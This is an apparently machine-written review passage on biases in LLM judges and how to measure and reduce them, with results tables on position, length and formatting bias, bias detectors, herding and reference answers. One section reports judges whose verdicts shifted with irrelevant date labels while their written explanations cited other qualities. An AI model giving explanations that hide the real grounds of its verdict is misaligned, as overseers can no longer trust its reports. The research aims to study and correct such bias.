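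Position bias was at most 0.04 in all five judges, but Soumik's conclusion that it is negligible is too strong, because the test used two identical answers. A judge can call identical answers a tie and still favour one position when the answers differ. GPT-4o seems to do this. It called 14 ties on MT-Bench with the plain prompt and 83 after a position swap, and it had a clear position bias in the rerun of the CALM tests.

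Some later models still show position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these, it picked whichever summary came second in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in only 142 comparisons, and its preference for the second position was much weaker.

### Gains on one benchmark, losses on another

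The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on MT-Bench and the correct verdict on LLMBar. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Test | Baseline | Position swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| | LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
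| | LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| | LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| | LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| | LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%. Only these two gains remain significant in both of Soumik's statistical analyses after correcting for the twenty combinations of judge and remedy tested. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remains significant in one of them. With 400 pairs, the experiment would usually fail to detect an improvement smaller than 4 or 5 points, so the small changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could be real or due to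 chance.

With the combined prompt, Flash scored 71.0% and Claude 69.5%, a difference of six pairs out of 400. Soumik emphasises that the cheaper model did better, but so small a difference is no good reason to think Flash is more accurate. The result does support using Flash, because it did about as well at about $0.001 per evaluation, against $0.015 for Claude.

The rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most 2.2 points, and it lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points. Reasoning alone was the safest choice because it never lowered a judge's score on either benchmark. The combined prompt was the riskiest, raising Llama's score by 4.5 points on MT-Bench but lowering it by 13 on LLMBar.

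Ties explain much of this pattern. People called a tie on 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs, but four of the five judges did so on only 12 to 17 with the plain prompt. A position swap adds ties because it records one whenever the two orders give different verdicts. It can't turn a wrong choice into the right one, so apart from random variation between runs, it can improve accuracy only on pairs that people called a tie. For Flash, it corrected 31 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong. LLMBar has no ties, so every added tie there is an error, and all five judges lost between 1.5 and 11.1 points of accuracy.

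By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 called 98 ties with the plain prompt, almost exactly as many as people did, but its low agreement shows that many were on the wrong pairs. Reasoning cut its ties to 14 and brought the 13-point improvement on LLMBar. The combined prompt produced 50 ties on MT-Bench, compared with 131 for the plain swap. A judge that compares the answers more carefully changes its verdict less often when their order is swapped, so fewer of its correct verdicts end up as ties.

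The combined prompt improved agreement with the people who graded MT-Bench without removing the largest bias, which was towards formatting. Claude's formatting bias went from 0.68 to 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.74, whereas reasoning alone reduced them to 0.49 and 0.60. The combined prompt also made four of the five judges more favourable to long answers. For example, GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The human graders may like long answers too, in which case part of the improved agreement could come from the judges moving closer to a human bias.

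### How a forced tie discards a correct verdict

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is Canberra, and the other is Sydney, presented in a warm and well-organised paragraph. The judge favours whichever answer comes first. It assigns the Canberra answer a 95% chance of being better when that answer comes first, but 45% when it comes second, and so picks Sydney in the second case.

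The two verdicts disagree, so a position swap returns a tie. The tie rule counts only which answer won each time, so it ignores that the judge was nearly certain in one order and almost undecided in the other. Averaging the two probabilities for Canberra takes this difference into account and gives (95% + 45%) / 2 = 70%, so Canberra wins.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe a more exact correction. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, with answers in both orders, and modelled the log odds of each verdict (the natural logarithm of the probability for an answer divided by the probability against it) as a sum:

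log odds for an answer when it comes first = preference + order effect

log odds for the same answer when it comes second = preference − order effect

Averaging the two lines cancels the order effect. In the example, 95% corresponds to log odds of 2.94 and 45% to −0.20. The two log odds average 1.37, which converts back to 80%. Under this model, averaging probabilities always picks the same winner as averaging log odds, but it makes the preference look weaker, here 70% instead of 80%. The difference doesn't matter if someone only wants a winner, but it can distort a ranking or a training reward based on the size of the preference.

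The correction assumes that answer order shifts a judge's log odds by the same amount for every pair. It also needs probabilities, which a developer can estimate from repeated verdicts. If the judge picks the same answer every time, however, the estimated log odds are infinite, and averaging the probabilities instead is safer. Cai and colleagues also stress that a judge with no order effect may still disagree with people about which answer is better.

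How much a tie lowers a judge's score also depends on the scoring rule. When one answer is clearly better but the judge's pick depends on the order, a single comparison in a random order is right half the time. Soumik counts a tie as completely wrong, so turning 20 such pairs into ties loses 10 correct verdicts on average. If a tie earned half a point, as it does in many rankings, the average loss would be zero. Soumik's reason for the stricter rule is that many users of a judge need a definite choice.

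### Telling the judge to ignore something

The easiest remedy is to instruct the judge in the prompt to disregard length, order or citations. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested how well such instructions work. Their judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and the irrelevant feature was citation-like display, such as source titles and sentence numbers.

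With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with these marks in 85.8% of pairs whose content was otherwise the same. Newer judges in the CALM rerun did the opposite, but that experiment used invented citations, so judges may distrust implausible sources more than they distrust citations in general. The two experiments also used different models.

Zhao and colleagues then wrote five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to one that required a tie whenever the answers were equally correct. The stricter prompts eliminated the unwanted preference for citations. Judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones, with at least 93% accuracy in the clearest cases.

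The damage appeared on 100 pairs where both answers reached the same correct conclusion but one left out a step in the evidence. Two annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of them. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude picked the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and they called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 picked it only 2% of the time. That prompt was deliberately extreme, but judges had already started to miss the better answer under less strict prompts. The strictest prompt would have looked completely successful in a test that used only equivalent answers.

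A two-call procedure avoided the loss. In the first call, a model rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, evidence and missing steps, without source labels. In the second, the judge compared the records. The three judges picked the complete answer at least 97% of the time, at five to six times the cost. However, the first call did some of the judging, because it already listed what was missing.

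Detailed instructions also had a limited effect on bias in pointwise scores. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a minimal request for a score from 1 to 10 with a prompt that added a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. The longer prompt lowered scores overall but hardly changed how many points an answer lost for each irrelevant feature.

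### Training a second model to catch bias

If instructions don't remove a bias, a separate model can check the verdict. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained small detector models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to do this. The detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis, and labels the verdict biased or unbiased. If the label is "biased", the judge receives the analysis and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector labels the verdict unbiased or the process reaches a limit. Because the method doesn't change the judge, it also works with models whose weights are private.

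To make the training examples, the team took pairs that a judge had graded correctly, added a cue, and checked whether the judge's verdict became wrong. A larger model wrote an explanation for each case, and the team kept only explanations that reached the right conclusion about bias. This left about 1,670 examples covering length, order, claimed majorities and emotional tone.

The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 37 points on the length test, 10 on the claimed-majority test and 8.5 on the tone test. In the order test, it raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 7 points. Instructing Llama 3.1-70B to avoid the bias raised its accuracy on the length test from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%.

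The length test is extreme, though, because the right answer is a bare number about two tokens (word fragments) long and the wrong one is a worked solution of about 139 tokens. On two outside benchmarks with less artificial pairs, the same detector added only 1 to 2 points on average, while the 14-billion-parameter version added 5 to 11.

| Bias and benchmark | No detector | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
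|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, LLMBar | 68.1% | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| Verbosity, JudgeBench | 70.5% | 72.6% | 77.3% |
| Claimed majority, LLMBar | 69.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Claimed majority, JudgeBench | 57.8% | 59.5% | 62.4% |

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from detecting bias, because the analysis compares the two answers and so works partly as a second opinion on which is better. On the length test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's label, and to 91.2% when it received the full analysis. A fair control would be a second opinion from a model of the same size, with no mention of bias. Some judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, kept their verdicts after a warning more often than others.

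Training a model specifically to judge does not guarantee that it will be less biased. Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading, chose the better answer in 1.4% of pairs when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2, which was also trained for grading, remained highly susceptible to several of the twelve biases it tested.

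### Finding biases by comparing judges with people

The detector can check only for biases its makers have thought of. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) presents HUB-J, a method that searches for biases where a judge and human raters disagree. For example, if the judge often favours answers with many headings when the raters do not, headings may be biasing it.

HUB-J then measures each suspected bias by changing the relevant feature of an answer and recording how far the judge's decision moves. It does this on pairs where the judge and human raters agree, because the original verdict is more likely to be right and a change is therefore easier to interpret. Finally, a regression removes the estimated effect from the judge's verdicts. For example, if headings add 0.8 to an answer's log odds and the judge's log odds for an answer with headings are +0.5 (a 62% preference), removing the effect lowers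 them to −0.3 (43%), and the other answer wins.

The correction needs no retraining. It detected both known and new biases and consistently reduced the number of verdicts that changed because of a bias, but this does not necessarily mean that more verdicts were correct.

Human verdicts are valuable here because, as with self-preference, a judge's choices alone cannot separate a bias from a real difference in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that a correction based only on the judge's comparisons depends on assuming which explanation is true. Developers can avoid this assumption by using some answers of known quality, or pairs designed to separate quality from the feature the judge may favor. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the second approach by having a teacher model insert possible biases into test data, so the search needs no human verdicts.

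Remedies that rely on human verdicts can preserve human biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence separately for groups such as pairs in which one answer is much longer. It defines bias as the gap between that confidence and the rate at which people prefer an answer, so a judge that favors long answers as much as people do counts as unbiased. The method improved the prediction of human preferences on five datasets, which is the right goal for someone who wants to please users, but not for someone who wants to know which answer is correct.

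### Do a judge's reasons reveal its grounds?

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether a judge's explanation reveals any bad reasons behind its verdict, which would make the verdict easier to check. Six judges compared pairs of answers or stories that carried irrelevant labels, such as "new (2025)" and "old (1950)". The team swapped the labels, measured how much the choices shifted, and counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label.

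Claude 3 Haiku picked the first of two creative texts 71 percentage points more often when that text was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old", but its explanations never mentioned the date. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on factual answers, also without mentioning the date. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found the same omission, with judges citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

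Judges that mentioned the dates in their explanations were not necessarily fairer either. On factual answers, Gemma 3-27B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively. Some of that shift may be reasonable because a date can matter for a factual answer, but a shift is harder to justify when comparing stories.

The response format listed the choice before the reason. If the judges followed that order, their reasons could not have influenced their verdicts. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to prevent this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, supported by quotations. It then scores the answers using only those notes, which it cannot change.

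In one test, five small open models compared two summaries, one of them padded. When the models were asked for a direct verdict, padding raised that summary's share of verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. The increase grew to 9 to 14 points when the prompt listed criteria, but was at most 2 points with locked notes.

The harm from listing criteria seems to contradict Soumik's finding that reasoning is usually safe, but the prompts may explain the difference. Under the criteria prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print, the judge must give its verdict before a short explanation, so it may have used the criteria to justify a choice it had already made.

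Locked notes look promising, but judges using them also called far more ties. Ties were correct for most of the test pairs, which had the same content. The results don't show whether the judges would still pick the better summary when there is a real difference, an ability that strict prompts damaged in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The paper also covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

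Reasoning can therefore improve a judge's verdict without reliably explaining it. A developer still needs a perturbation test to find out whether a label or a heading affected the verdict.

### Which gains should carry over to newer judges

No trial described here tested these remedies on the judges of late 2026, whose biases differ from those of GPT-4o's generation. Remedies that correct a bias in one fixed direction are the least likely to work on the newer judges. The detector's training examples treat a preference for long answers as the error, but the newest judges tend to penalize padding, so its warnings could push them further in the wrong direction. However, the detector still worked in a test where the longer answer was always right. It would also have little to correct when judges are shown claims that a majority prefers one answer, because such claims no longer sway most of the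 new LLM judges much.

Position swap works whichever position the judge favors, but its benefit depends on how often order changes the verdict. For LLM judges with little position bias, it would mostly catch noise while doubling the number of judgments. Typed decision models are better candidates because they still have a clear position bias. Their users can also average the log odds over both orders to avoid forced ties.

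Instructing a judge to reason explicitly will probably help newer models less than it helped Claude Sonnet 4, because many of them already reason before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an early model of this kind, gained almost nothing from the instruction on either benchmark.

Developers should be able to reuse methods such as HUB-J on new judges, but they will have to re-estimate the corrections for each one. For formatting, Soumik recommends converting both answers to the same format before judging. This would work whichever format a judge favors, but it was not one of the nine strategies in the trial, and it could remove a table or list that made an answer more useful. The rerun of the CALM tests did not include formatting, so it does not show whether the newest judges still have this bias, which was the largest in Soumik's trial.

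## Experiments on what a grader is shown: other opinions and reference answers

A grader often sees other material besides a question and its answers. Annotation software may display a model's suggested label, and a judge's prompt may include a reference answer or a discussion among other models. This material can supply knowledge the grader lacks, but it can also lead the grader to a wrong verdict. The newest LLM judges mostly ignored a bare claim about what the majority preferred, but someone else's actual answer gives them more information to base a verdict on.

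### The same answer, with and without the discussion

In a multi-agent system, several LLMs work on one question and may revise their answers after reading one another's. The judge that grades the final answer may also read the discussion. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) point out in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* that the discussion can then affect the score both by changing the answer and by changing how the judge rates it.

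To separate the two effects, the experimenters had a model answer a question in one to three sentences, read the views of six named people, and answer again. They had written the views so that all six were correct, all six gave the same wrong answer, or the six split evenly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each final answer supported the wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model simply answered twice, 9.0% after six correct views and 32.6% after six wrong ones. With six wrong views, support for the wrong claim was 25.5% when nobody had a title and 39.7% when one person had a title such as "team leader".

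Judges then rated each final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5 under two conditions. In the blind condition, the judge saw only the question and the answer. In the informed condition, it also saw the six views. The answer was the same in both, so any systematic difference in the ratings came from showing the judge those views.

Guerra and colleagues estimated one number per judge, gamma, for this reaction:

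log odds of a high rating when informed = log odds when blind + gamma × d

Here d is +1 if all six views were correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if all were wrong. Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of giving an answer a high rating when it sees no other views. With Mistral-7B's gamma of +0.64, that chance rises to 65% after six correct views and falls to 35% after six wrong ones. With Gemma-2-9B's gamma of −0.33, it falls to 42% after six correct views and rises to 58% after six wrong ones.

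| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | not tested | not tested |

The signs stayed the same when the researchers removed every rating in which a judge graded a model from its own family. The sizes for the two OpenAI models come from separate calculations, so they are not directly comparable with the rest.

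Gamma doesn't show that Mistral conforms to the group or that Gemma opposes it, because gamma ignores whether the answer agreed with the six views. A judge that always sided with the group would lower gamma when it marked up a wrong answer that repeated six wrong views, and raise gamma when it marked down a correct answer that contradicted them. Both judges could therefore be conforming. The experiment shows that the discussion changes the ratings, but not why.

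Averaging over a panel could hide the problem, since Mistral's shift and Gemma's would partly cancel out, so Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting each judge's results separately. The judges also disagreed in the blind condition, where no discussion could sway them. The four open models' ratings in that condition had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

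Four of the six judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the two OpenAI models rated only the TruthfulQA answers. The discussions were also artificial. These results are a good reason to run the blind and informed comparison on a current judge, but they don't reliably predict how large the shift would be.

### Visible votes

People also react to earlier opinions, but ordinary voting records can't show how much, since a comment with many up-votes may attract more just by being good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning the starting votes of comments on a news website. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, more than 100,000 comments started with an extra up-vote, an extra down-vote or neither.

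The false up-vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25%. The false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but other users offset them with up-votes, so it had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013) adds in a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the first vote did not seem to attract a different kind of voter. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

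On a site that ranks AI answers, visible votes let chance early votes bias later ones. More voters would not average out this bias, because the later votes depend on the first one. Hiding the tally until a person has voted removes this influence with almost no downside.

However, group discussion does not always lead to herding. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* tested whether the person who opens a discussion steers its outcome. At the machine learning conference ICML 2020, the researchers influenced who spoke first so that the openers' opinions differed between two groups of papers. The groups' acceptance rates did not differ significantly, and reviewers' scores changed little during the discussion. Unlike the voters, these reviewers had scored the paper before the discussion, which may have protected them from herding. But the trial did not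 vary whether reviewers scored first, and they also had expertise that the voters may have lacked.

### Rubber-stamping a model's label

In many annotation jobs, a model now suggests a label and a person confirms or corrects it. Dietz and colleagues call it the rubber-stamp effect when people blindly trust these labels and stop reviewing them critically.

Annotators may accept many suggestions because the suggestions are right, so comparing them with a control group that sees none is a fairer test of rubber-stamping than the acceptance rate. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 annotators, most of whom marked the themes in quotations from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation. Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text with a note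 that they came from AI, or as highlighted options.

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 people chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

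The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 came entirely from changes in the human labels treated as correct. A developer who tested GPT-4 against the assisted labels would greatly overestimate its performance.

The suggestions also changed what annotators found in the conversations. Annotators working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotations, and those who saw text suggestions found it in 19. Agreement among annotators rose, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable labels, but these annotators had all read the same suggestions. They also felt more confident. They did not work faster, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were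 helpful.

It is less clear whether the labels got worse. The themes are subjective, and some annotators may have accepted a suggestion because it pointed out something they had missed. Experimenters can tell good advice from bad only on tasks with known answers.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used such a task. They asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. They counted the last seven, of which four were wrong, and calculated two error rates:

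undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected / all correct suggestions

Someone who accepts every suggestion has an undercorrection rate of 100% and an overcorrection rate of 0%. That person would be right on only three of these seven figures, but would be right 95% of the time in a job where 95% of the suggestions were correct. Both rates are needed because overall accuracy can be high even when someone accepts everything without checking.

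Annotators caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. They seem to have missed these more from a lack of knowledge than from blind trust in the suggestions. On one table, the suggestion was correct but seeing why took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people got it right.

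Several plausible remedies did little. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions, which might have made people more careful. When annotators had to supply the correct figure for each error they reported, they accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with this extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis, although Beck and colleagues present the extra work as a danger. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, though the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

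All of Beck and colleagues' annotators saw suggestions, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes they would have made unaided. A better measure would combine planted errors with Schroeder and colleagues' control group:

rubber-stamping = share who accept a wrong label − share who choose the same label unaided

If 60% of assisted annotators accept a wrong label that 25% would have chosen anyway, the suggestion accounts for 35 percentage points.

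### A verdict before the context

The same remedy suits human raters and LLM judges. The grader records a verdict before seeing anyone else's, then sees the other opinion and may revise. The first verdict is independent, and the difference between the first and final verdicts shows how much the other opinion mattered. Guerra and colleagues suggest this order for judges of multi-agent systems. A developer would have to make two separate calls, because a judge that receives everything in one prompt has already read the other opinion when it writes its first verdict.

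Full blinding, in which the grader never sees the other opinions, is simpler and cheaper, but it discards any useful evidence they contain, such as a source that another model found. Neither Guerra and colleagues nor the two annotation experiments tested whether an independent first verdict makes the final one more accurate. The case for an independent first verdict rests on the size of the influence it avoids. Human annotators may lose little by not seeing suggestions, because the suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment saved no time.

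### Questions the judge can't answer itself

An independent verdict is of little use if the grader doesn't know the subject. Guerra and colleagues tested this by having their four open judges rate one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt as a reference.

| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
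| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the averages | 1.59 | 3.30 |

The right-hand column is a best case because the correct answer being graded was identical to the judge's reference, so the judge only had to notice the match. The left-hand column is more informative, since it shows that without a reference, these small judges gave more than a quarter of the correct answers a 3 or lower. The statistical model that combined their ratings still passed its technical checks, because those checks test whether the calculation is stable, not whether the ratings measure correctness.

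In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested judges on harder material. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Human experts marked each answer three times, and the researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear verdict. They then had LLM judges pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. Each judge was given no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or one written by a person.

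The experts had also marked the judges' own answers, so the team could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
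| | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o agreed only weakly with the experts on questions it could not answer, and agreement fell further when it used its own answer as the key. A human reference answer brought kappa back to 0.83. Questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder in other ways too, but the recovery suggests that missing knowledge was the main problem. The reference mattered more than the size of the judge. On the questions each had missed, the small Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 with a human reference, while Llama 3.3-70B reached only 0.39 without one, although the two sets of questions differ.

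These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer more of the questions. But newer judges will have the same difficulty with harder problems, because developers most need to test new models at the limit of what any model can do.

A model can write the reference and a person can check it. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, using questions it had answered correctly. Across five judges, kappa was 0.61 with the checked references, 0.69 with human-written ones and 0.46 with none. The difference between checked and human-written references could be due to chance. Checking takes less work than writing, since the financial professionals had needed about an hour to produce and verify each question and answer. However, a judge that uses its own answer as the reference tends to favour its own work more.

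### Wrong references and narrow ones

Using reference answers without checking them is risky. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 MT-Bench questions, they found that 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. When they edited good references to contain a mistake, kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 with no reference. A reference answer to an unrelated question did not have this effect (0.50), probably because the judges could see that it was irrelevant.

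Sometimes a judge instead ignores its reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference provided. In one example, they changed the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges should then have marked an answer that named Joyce John II as correct.

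On SciQ, a set of science questions, this swap cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a judge would score by rejecting every answer (50%). GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, since Qwen-3-30B fell to 49.3% and its "thinking" version only to 85.2%. But asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not solve the problem, nor did giving them examples or more detailed instructions. The loss almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges had understood the task.

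A judge that rejects a reference because it seems absurd will make a mistake if the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example after an election. Judges mostly followed wrong references in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment and rejected them in Lee and colleagues', but the references differed. The first experiment used subtle changes to answers about difficult finance questions, while many of the swaps in the second contradicted well-known facts. More plausible swaps there cut GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ by 22 points instead of 49. A judge is therefore most likely to follow a bad reference on topics where its own knowledge is weakest, and those are also the topics where it most needs a correct reference.

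A correct reference answer can still mislead a judge if it lists only some of the correct answers. Suppose the task is to name a novel by Jane Austen, and the reference is *Emma*. A judge that only compares the answer's text with the reference would reject *Persuasion*. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges given only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

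*Beyond Case Law* (2026) measured the effect on questions about legislation. Human raters accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers, while the LLM judge accepted 62.1%. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors in summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so it may be chance. Either way, a reference suits a question with one acceptable answer. For open questions, the developer can list several acceptable answers or tell the judge to accept any well-founded alternative. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, uses the second method.

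### How well judges match experts

Expert graders are the obvious remedy for a knowledge gap, and an LLM judge is an attractive alternative if it can match them, but how well it does so varies with the task. In *PRBench* (2025), professionals write the criteria for each question, and the judge only decides whether an answer meets each one. On 101 tasks, average kappa with two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. In *QuArch* (2025), 11 computer architecture specialists graded 925 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched their consensus 89% of the time.

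By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that an LLM's marks differed substantially from those of the examiners for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a body that hears public procurement disputes. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Those that compared LLM judges with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but reliability varied widely between tasks. LLM judges may do better when experts have already broken the question into narrow criteria, because most of the professional judgment is then in the rubric. These studies also differ in field and model, so they can't confirm that explanation.

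Experts disagree as well. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports the marks for one answer from a Thai bar exam. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The answer left out a section of the law that the strictest examiner considered decisive. The LLM judges also identified the omission but deducted much less for it, so the disagreement was over how much the error mattered, not over the law. A single examiner's mark would have been a poor standard for testing the LLM judges, and their close agreement with each other doesn't show that their marks were right.

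Even one person's verdicts can be unstable. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that on complex tasks, human verdicts on about a third of pairs differed between the two answer orders. Expert grading therefore needs at least two people per item and written guidance on how heavily to penalize each kind of error.

### Search tools, second judges and known answers

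If nobody has written a reference answer, a developer can give the judge relevant facts instead. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this on 500 pairs and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. A judge without help scored 0.645, one with relevant facts scored 0.852, and one with a reference answer scored 0.919. Part of the reference answer's advantage was again mechanical, because correct answers repeated the reference.

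A judge with a search tool should gain less than this, since it must also find the right facts and recognise them. Li and colleagues describe medical judges that look up clinical guidelines, drug references or patient records before giving a verdict. Unlike a reference answer, the facts a judge finds can support a correct answer nobody thought to list.

Adding a second LLM judge is less promising. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 errors that a version of the typed decision model Jev made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three LLM judges repeated the same error in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. The median of the three LLMs' verdicts was never more accurate than the best judge in the comparison, and on one set of essays it was 12.8 points worse. *GPBam* cites a more favourable result from German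 exam scripts, where pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks. Although pooling can correct individual slips, it can't supply a fact that every judge lacks, and the models in the German study had the full grading context.

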